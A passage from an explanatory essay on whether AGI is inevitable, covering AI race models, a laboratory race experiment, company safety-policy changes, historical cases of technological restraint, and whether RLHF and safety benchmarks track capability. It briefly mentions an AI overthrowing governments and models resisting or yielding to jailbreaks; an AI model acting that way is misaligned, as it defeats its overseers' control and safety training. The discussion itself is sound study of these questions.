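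*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published a month later by the same economists, models firms that can vary their speed and start again after a pause. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of a firm's top speed of developing capabilities. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

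The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of racing firms, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If that firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. Slowing down is then a mistake. If the rival would respond by keeping to the safe pace too, both firms would do better than in a race. The danger and the profits are the same either way, so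 whether the firms race depends on what they expect of each other.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. At g = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a firm that can develop a model for months before anyone outside sees it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if that delay is short enough.

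### How much haste competition might add

None of these models gives an estimate in months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts one for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Reaching the more advanced AI early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

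Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for everyone and maximises the companies' joint value. The results are as follows:

| Scenario | Months to complete the stretch | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
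| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The gap arises because a racing company asks much more of a month's delay than the industry as a whole would. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers H by 0.0025, which is simply the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A company in a race of N firms requires a reduction of

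N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5). For three companies, this comes to 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the second term reflects the incentive to win the prize.

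Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not findings of his model. He then assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that behaviour. The model's results are the 69 months, the 6%, and the shares of the difference in risk due to the prize and to the shared danger. Those shares depend on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference if he removes it first and 39% if he removes it second. The shares also depend on the starting risk. When he starts from 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the average share due to the prize falls from 65% to 44%.

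The 69 months also depend on the optimistic assumption that safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate while capabilities research gets 0.06% of computing power and almost stops. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra time, slowing down would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and the companies would not choose it, nor would a common rule require it.

In Gan's model, companies also respond to safety requirements by going faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company must use for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from serving customers. The risk falls to 54%, still far above the risk under the common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

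### Why the models disagree

In most of the models, adding competitors increases the danger. The models differ on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would deter anyone from racing. Tan says it would not, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make racing unsustainable.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a worse disaster makes the leader more careful. This is easy to miss because they fix the payoffs at 0 and 1. Enmity in their model is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 10, and losing and disaster are both worth 0, enmity is 1. If disaster is worth −10 instead, enmity drops to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.3 the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

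The models differ here because their competitors have different amounts of control over the risk. A team in the 2013 model can lower it by taking more care, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can lower it by holding back together. Tan's players face the same catastrophe whether they deploy first or second, so fear of it gives them no reason to wait. Which model fits AGI depends on how much a company can do in practice to reduce the risk. A company that is months ahead can spend some of that time on safety, but one that expects a reckless rival to deploy next week can do much less.

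The models also differ on whether it is dangerous for competitors to know one another's capabilities. In the 2013 model it is, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models this knowledge usually helps. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can use this knowledge only to work out how much risk they need to take to win. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is holding back, and speed up if it isn't. AI companies are closer to this second case because they train new AI systems every few months.

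Publishing research has a different effect from revealing how capable a model is. Gan finds that if every company published its capabilities findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model does not include.

The models also differ on whether rivals would slow down if one company did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large and speed up if it is small.

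### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simulated race, rather than assuming, as game theorists do, that competitors calculate. Its 338 participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

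The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. This risk applied if the player won or tied.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players whose risk could reach 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those whose risk could reach only 60%. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

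The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players reacted to their opponent's last move. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise similar analysis that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The effect of being behind also depended on the player's own last move. The estimates suggest that it did not push players who had just chosen Unsafe further toward risk. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone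 should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

The experiment is little help in estimating how much danger competition adds, because every participant was in a race. Measuring that would have required a comparison group who developed the technology without an opponent. Reckless players also endangered only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI company endangers everyone. Unlike the players, companies have boards, lawyers and months to decide. But the habit of matching a rival's risks may carry over to companies, as it needs no elaborate calculation and they have since written it into policy.

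### What companies have done

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains how the company will handle severe risks from its models. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The reasoning is that once one dangerous system is available, strict safeguards on a second prevent less harm. To make an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival, to avoid a race to the bottom.

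If every company followed this rule, none would lower its safeguards first. But if one company ignored it, all the others could lower theirs to just above that company's level, much as participants in the experiment copied an opponent's risky move. The clause only permits OpenAI to reduce its safeguards, and does not show that it has.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also said that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. The new policy separates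 what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

According to *Time*'s report on the change, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is roughly what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula predicts, since a leader can take more care when its lead is larger.

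Tan cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and said that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing number of reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. It also explains that competition still gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, because customers dislike unreliable products. Companies have much less reason to investigate a rare catastrophe whose harm would fall mostly on other people.

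Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, uses the race model to explain why company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on AI. They may want rules that bind everyone, which would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

All this fits the models but is a weak test of them. A company that wanted to drop an expensive commitment for profit would have good reason to blame its competitors. Anthropic's other two reasons might also have been enough without a race. A better test would be whether companies take more care when their lead grows and less when it shrinks, with the same managers and similar AI models. The policy changes of 2025 and 2026 show that companies consider competition an acceptable public reason for promising less, but they don't show how much less careful the companies became.

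### How a race could end

Several of the models include a way to stop the race. Tan's players are the most persistent in racing, but Tan finds that they would stop deploying at a loss if the first to deploy faced a liability equal to the combined cost of a catastrophe to both players. Nobody could collect this after human extinction, so it would have to deter developers beforehand, for instance by requiring them to prove a system safe or pay before deploying it. Alternatively, Tan proposes making the winner share enough of the prize that coming second is no longer a disaster.

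*Racing to the Precipice* gives the same advice in terms of enmity. If the teams trust one another, merge, or agree on common aims, losing is less bad for them, and the leader can take more care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyzes one way to reduce enmity, in which firms promise in advance to share the winner's profits. When no firm is clearly ahead, such a promise can in theory produce complete safety in the 2013 model and leave every firm better off. Firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. A firm that is already well ahead has less reason to sign, so the timing matters.

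These remedies need an enforcer, and the models do not include one. Gan's common rule works because he assumes it binds every company, while Tan's players race because he assumes nothing binds them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that one of the teams will build AI, so their model can't be evidence that somebody has to build it. The same caution applies to states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China, but think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

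The models therefore give good reason to expect companies to rush and take less care for as long as they compete without a binding agreement. This supports the default reading of the arrival claim, because it explains why developers who fear AGI build it anyway, but it does not support the inevitability reading. An agreement that firms could verify and enforce would change the payoffs that make them race, and the models don't rule one out.

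## The case that building AGI is a choice

An enforceable agreement could end a race, but we can't tell from game theory whether people would ever make one. Critics of the claim that AGI is inevitable look for the answer in history and in the AI industry. They can refute the claim by showing that a single feasible action would delay AGI by decades, even if nobody is likely to take it.

The critics make three arguments:

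- People have held back other technologies, including some with strong incentives behind them.
- So few companies and people can push AI forward that stopping them is practicable.
- Calling AGI inevitable helps to bring it about, which suits the people building it.

### Restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that people around her who feared AI were willing to try to build a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it absurd to try to coordinate a halt. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objects to this double standard. She also suspects that people treat any nonzero force as infinite, so they dismiss a halt that can't last forever as no halt at all and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project as worthless.

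Some of her historical examples involve neglect. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The journalist Garrison Lovely similarly argues in the Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025) that the computing power to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people didn't know it was worth doing. Such neglect is poor evidence about AGI, because investors now know that AI is worth a great deal.

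Deliberate restraint is better evidence, and Grace thinks it is common. Her most striking example is that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and law, gives a much longer list of examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog. It includes radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

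This long list proves little by itself. The strength of the evidence depends on whether people gave each technology up, delayed it or simply found it unprofitable, as well as on who enforced the restraint and whether rivals went ahead.

### Genes and cloning

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create new diseases. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. These ruled out a few experiments and let the rest proceed in suitably sealed laboratories. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years. By 1982 regulators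 had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The biologists delayed some of their work by months and a little of it by years. They enforced the moratorium themselves, and then their funders took over enforcement. Western laboratories largely complied. But from the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, in breach of a treaty it had signed.

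The world has gone without human cloning for far longer. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, though the United States never passed a federal ban. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. Lovely notes that nobody has cloned a human, although it has been technically possible for over a decade. A few people have claimed to have done it but haven't produced evidence.

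Countries have held back from making inheritable edits to the genes of human embryos, though one scientist notoriously went ahead. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the next year. Grace finds this case especially telling because countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though the technology could make them more competitive. She thinks people too readily picture coordination as a miraculous world government, when stigma and shared opinion are often enough.

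Limits on human cloning and embryo editing do show how restraint can work, but the incentives to pursue either were weak. Few would-be parents need cloning, and it was dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A government that edited embryos to raise a cleverer population would wait twenty years for the benefit, so its rivals would have no urgent reason to respond.

### Airliners and reactors

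In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after protests about noise and pollution and doubts about cost. Two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. Britain, France and the Soviet Union went ahead with their own airliners. The British and French Concorde flew commercially from 1976 to 2003, but the Soviet version carried passengers for only about seven months. Airlines bought so few Concordes that neither Britain nor France gained much from building it. The American ban made the business worse by closing off overland routes, but the technology was mostly unprofitable, and fuel costs and small cabins would have hurt it anyway. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

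Nuclear power is a better test, since it produces electricity, which everyone buys. Lovely blames fear of catastrophe for "stifling regulations and outright bans". Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany closed its last in 2023. National governments enforced these decisions with voters' support.

*On Inevitability*, by Fernando Borretti, wrongly calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". France gets most of its electricity from reactors, China is building many more, and reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. People disagree about how much of the industry's decline in the West was due to safety rules and how much to cheap gas and badly managed construction. Germany's exit from nuclear power does show that a rich democracy can give up a valuable technology for decades while its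 neighbours keep using it. The neighbours' reactors did Germany no military harm, and Germans could import the electricity.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Lovely credits this restraint to deliberate statecraft, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. International inspectors monitor compliance with the treaty. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and offered many allies its own protection.

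India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons anyway, and North Korea signed, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. The nonproliferation system greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. It also let the states that already had the bomb keep it, though Lovely points out that the world's stockpile is now less than a fifth of its 1986 peak.

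The atomic bomb is a harder case for both sides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Lovely replies that the bomb of 1945 was an unlikely outcome and that it was built because Americans mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who said that without the American wartime project "it's actually not clear to me when or possibly even if" anyone would have built one.

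People's choices could plausibly change when a technology such as AGI arrives, but much less plausibly whether it arrives. Physicists everywhere knew about nuclear fission by 1939, and Britain and the Soviet Union both started bomb projects during the war. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949, helped by spies inside the American project. Without that help, and without the proof that a bomb would work, it might have taken years longer.

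The end of the Manhattan Project is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a race by showing that there isn't one. In November 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project at about that time because its original purpose had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. The race that had justified the project was over, but the people in charge found other reasons to go on. They still had a war with Japan to finish, they had spent about two billion dollars, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The American government could have stopped the project, so continuing was a choice, but hardly anyone with the power to stop it seriously considered doing so.

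### How far to trust the lists

The people who compiled these lists were looking for restraint, and some of their examples may have other explanations. Maas includes electric cars, which were as common as petrol cars in America in the 1900s and which he thinks declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave the cars a short range. He also includes an American military programme to build "machines that think", which lost its funding in the early 1990s, but the programme had disappointed its sponsors and AI research continued elsewhere. He concedes that many governments gave up a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion drove the decision in only "a few cases". Maas has elsewhere put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which need further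 investigation.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget the ones that never got past the design stage. Maas says that when people come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced for it. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, makes the same complaint about technology in general: people see only the results of past decisions and assume "that there was no other path to the present".

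Nobody can say which bias is larger. To estimate how often restraint works, a historian would have to count all the dangerous and valuable technologies that people tried to hold back, including the failures, and none of these lists does that. The closest is the count of nuclear weapons programmes, which includes the countries that succeeded in building weapons. About three quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, though the total includes governments that only considered a programme. Some of today's examples of restraint will also turn out to have been delays, because a technology that nobody has built by 2026 may still arrive in 2050.

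In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues against excluding awkward cases, such as those from premodern societies, just because they don't resemble the modern world. He would include them all and then weigh each on its own terms. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether technology in general follows a fixed path, and critics of that idea easily have the better argument. Deciding whether AGI could be held back depends much more on how much weight each case deserves.

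### Why AI may be harder to hold back

Maas himself names several conditions that made restraint easier in the past but are weak or missing in AI. Many abandoned technologies needed long development, with uncertain returns and nothing to sell along the way. A single institution often controlled the work and could end it with one decision. AI companies, by contrast, sell each version of their systems and use the income to develop the next. The same model can help a chemist and a hacker, so a ban on the dangerous use would also block the useful one. And once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it and, with enough chips, run it.

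The historical cases resemble AI in these respects to very different degrees:

| Technology | Large profits in prospect? | Both civilian and military uses? | Easy to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human cloning | No | No | No |
| Embryo editing | Not soon | Hardly | Fairly |
| Supersonic airliners | No | Some | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Almost entirely military | No |

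Cloning, embryo editing and supersonic airliners are poor precedents for forgoing AGI, because people gave up little by forgoing them. Recombinant DNA is the strongest precedent, but it supports a short moratorium followed by rules rather than giving up a technology. Nuclear power is evidence that voters and regulators can defeat a commercial interest inside one country. Non-proliferation supports a narrower claim, that states can keep a decisive weapon from spreading for decades when making it requires something scarce that inspectors can watch. Advanced chips might be that scarce input for AI. But non-proliferation began after the bomb existed, and people who want to prevent AGI need to act before anyone has it.

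None of these is a case in which every capable country gave up a technology that promised both great profits and military advantage, so giving up AGI would be the first. That is a serious objection to anyone who expects restraint to come easily. But it leaves a great deal of room for delay, which is all the critics need to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable.

Grace argues that an AI system that would probably kill the people who built it has no commercial value to them, so there is "not some deep economic force" pulling them to make it. She compares it to a machine so useless that nobody has bothered to build one. Developers would have to believe this about their own system to be deterred, and most of them expect to profit from it. In some race models, developers would build the system even if they believed it would probably kill them, for fear that a rival would build it first.

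Matthew Barnett, replying to *What if we just didn't build AGI*, doubts that fear of rivals is the main problem. He argues that company leaders would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI would reach people outside the winning company, so each company already has good reason to weigh the risk much as society would. In his view, companies choose different speeds because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Barnett is right, better evidence of danger could slow them down without a treaty. But he plays down how much more the winner gets than everyone else. Developers who ask for common limits, as Amodei does, evidently don't think each company's own judgement is enough.

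Lovely also argues that AGI should be easier to stop than fossil fuels. Fossil fuels supply 82% of the world's energy, yet campaigners have helped to close a large share of America's coal plants. Nobody depends on AGI yet, so giving it up should hurt less, and a government could halt the development of more powerful systems while letting people keep the ones they have. This argument is strongest now and will weaken as people come to rely on AI that gets closer to AGI.

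### Few companies and few people

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that AGI development is too centralized to be inevitable. Nobody is going to stumble on superintelligence alone in a basement, he writes. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and the people able to advance the technology are so few that they keep moving from one company to another. He adds that even North Korea built a nuclear bomb, while only the United States and China are in the race for AGI and Europe hardly counts.

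His count is a little low, since Google also trains models at or near the frontier. His claim that these companies have too little political power to resist regulation also looks doubtful, given that their revenues are in the tens of billions of dollars. But his main point stands, and a government that wanted to stop frontier development on its territory would know which companies to target. Carl Shulman, who argued under *What if we just didn't build AGI* against the United States pausing alone, agrees that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from recklessly building an AI that would overthrow those governments. He doubts, however, that both will be convinced enough of the danger to use that power together.

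Lovely recalls a technology entrepreneur who said that regulating AI would be impossible "unless you control every line of written code". Lovely answers that frontier models need huge arrays of specialised chips, so rules could be limited to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run, leaving everyone else unmonitored.

The argument from concentration holds only for a limited time, though. As training gets cheaper, companies that can't afford to train frontier models now may be able to match today's frontier in a few years. Borretti also notes that the leading companies have adopted each new method at about the same time. He takes this as a sign of how small the field is, but it also suggests that removing one company would change little. Concentration shows only that a few government decisions could stop AGI for now.

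### A belief that helps to make itself true

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the important question about superintelligence is who benefits from making people believe it is coming. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he describes how the belief could bring about what it predicts. Investors fund AI companies because AGI seems near, researchers join those companies because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. Other approaches to AI, such as modest, locally run systems for health care or farming, run short of money, and eventually there seems to be no alternative. He calls the prophecy "a strategy for power" in a passage that Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes.

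Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, has a similar view of forecasts by technology executives. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of the podcast The Maybe, she describes a prediction as a command disguised as a description. Managers who hear that AI will soon do most office work buy the product and reorganise their companies around it, and the prediction comes true because they acted on it. A writer for the Cosmos Institute adds that believing the technology will come whatever anyone does relieves developers of guilt, because nobody is then to blame for hastening it. The writer calls this belief "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved.

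Borretti sees the same belief among people who want to make AI safe. Many of their organisations begin by announcing that superhuman AI will exist within a few years and that they are working to make it go well. *On Inevitability* argues that people who start from this assumption will keep looking for a safe path even if there isn't one, because they see death as the only alternative and overlook the option of preventing superintelligence. Borretti gives the example of mass unemployment. If AI did every job better than people, people would live on payments from a government that no longer needed their work. He thinks no constitution could protect them for long, and that the sensible response is not to build such an AI.

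Part of this argument is a matter of logic. A prophecy can be self-fulfilling only if the outcome depends on whether people believe it. So if belief in AGI is an important cause of AGI, AGI was not inevitable when the belief began. Lovely taunts believers in inevitability by asking why they bother convincing anybody.

Nobody has measured how large the effect is. Investors had other reasons to spend, including the revenue that AI companies were already earning, and publicity didn't produce the mathematical results of 2026. O'Sullivan wrote that predictions of superintelligence had very little to do with scientific consensus, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Knowing who benefits from a claim also doesn't settle whether it is true. Executives gain from investors' confidence in AGI, but Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, also holds a version of the claim that AGI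 will arrive.

The mechanism could also work in reverse. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing again. If so, an early pause would have some value as a demonstration, even if the AI systems it delayed were harmless.

### People who fear that a pause would work

Most of these critics want to stop or slow AI, so readers may suspect that they call it stoppable because they want it to be. wolajacy (2026), a LessWrong member who wants superintelligence, also thinks it can be stopped, and is dismayed by this. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy reverses the title of a well-known book against AI, writing "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

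The argument from momentum holds that only two fundamental forces drive AI forward, better chips and growing investment. Chips improve steadily but slowly, over decades. The speed of recent years comes from investment, which depends on market confidence that is easily lost. If governments paused AI, investors would leave and be hard to win back. The pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest, and people might never again have as good a chance to build AGI.

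Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger of a lasting stop to AI development, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people won't forget about it. She compares those who fear a lasting stop to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

Each of them has some historical support. Biologists went straight back to work after Asilomar, because the moratorium was short and they were all still there. The nuclear industry in several Western countries lost its suppliers and skilled builders during years with few orders, and has struggled to recover. The length of a pause would therefore matter a great deal. AI would also withstand a pause better than wolajacy allows, because researchers wouldn't forget their better methods and companies could go on earning money from the models they already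 had.

Neither writer shows that governments could be persuaded to pause. But both expect that a pause would delay AGI, and wolajacy fears that it would prevent AGI permanently.

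## Does safety research speed up AGI or hold it back?

Safety researchers might speed up or slow down AI development without meaning to, and if the effect is large, then when AGI arrives depends on their work. Some of their methods make models more useful, which brings in money for building better ones. A developer may also need good safeguards before it can release a model, and a safety failure can force it to stop training.

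### How a safety method made language models useful

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wanted. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the model. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Amodei, Christiano's manager at the time, persuaded him to use real people's judgements instead of simulated ones. Christiano's long-term aim was to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and he thought researchers should get the basic method working first.

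Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
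3. OpenAI trained the language model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model as the grader.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the contractors' choices, using the formula

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%.

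OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

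RLHF made the small model's existing abilities much easier to use, which customers pay for, but it did not give the model more knowledge than the large one had. It even lowered scores on some standard tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and mostly removed by mixing in some pretraining. The gains in safety were mixed. In tasks such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but when researchers told it to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

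### Whether RLHF brought AGI closer

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people who worried about AI risk concluded that safety researchers had sped up the arrival of AGI.

Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought there were too few safety researchers to account for much of AI's progress. Withholding useful methods might backfire, he argued, because companies would underestimate their models for longer and then advance more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He also thought researchers could hardly make progress on the harder alignment problems without first building the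 simple solution and seeing where it failed.

One commenter replied that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had done no good either. The answer was that doing something sooner can cause both benefit and harm, so people have to compare how large each is.

The commenters tried to estimate the harm. A critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that a lasting increase of 2–5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and would have multiplied its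 effect by three to five, which would turn one or two weeks into three to ten.

All these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the early practice RLHF gave companies in using reinforcement learning on language models. That technique has driven much of AI's progress since 2024, so if RLHF brought it forward, the speedup could have been months. But researchers would probably have tried it on language models before long anyway, since they had already used reinforcement learning on games for years and it doesn't need human raters where a computer can check the answers.

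### When safety scores track capability

If most safety work were like RLHF, funding more of it would speed up AI development. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines a closely related problem, whether many tests of a model's safety actually measure its capabilities.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most:

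capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a test and w is the weight of that test. The resulting score accounted for 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

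| What a high score on the safety test means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | −43% to −28% |
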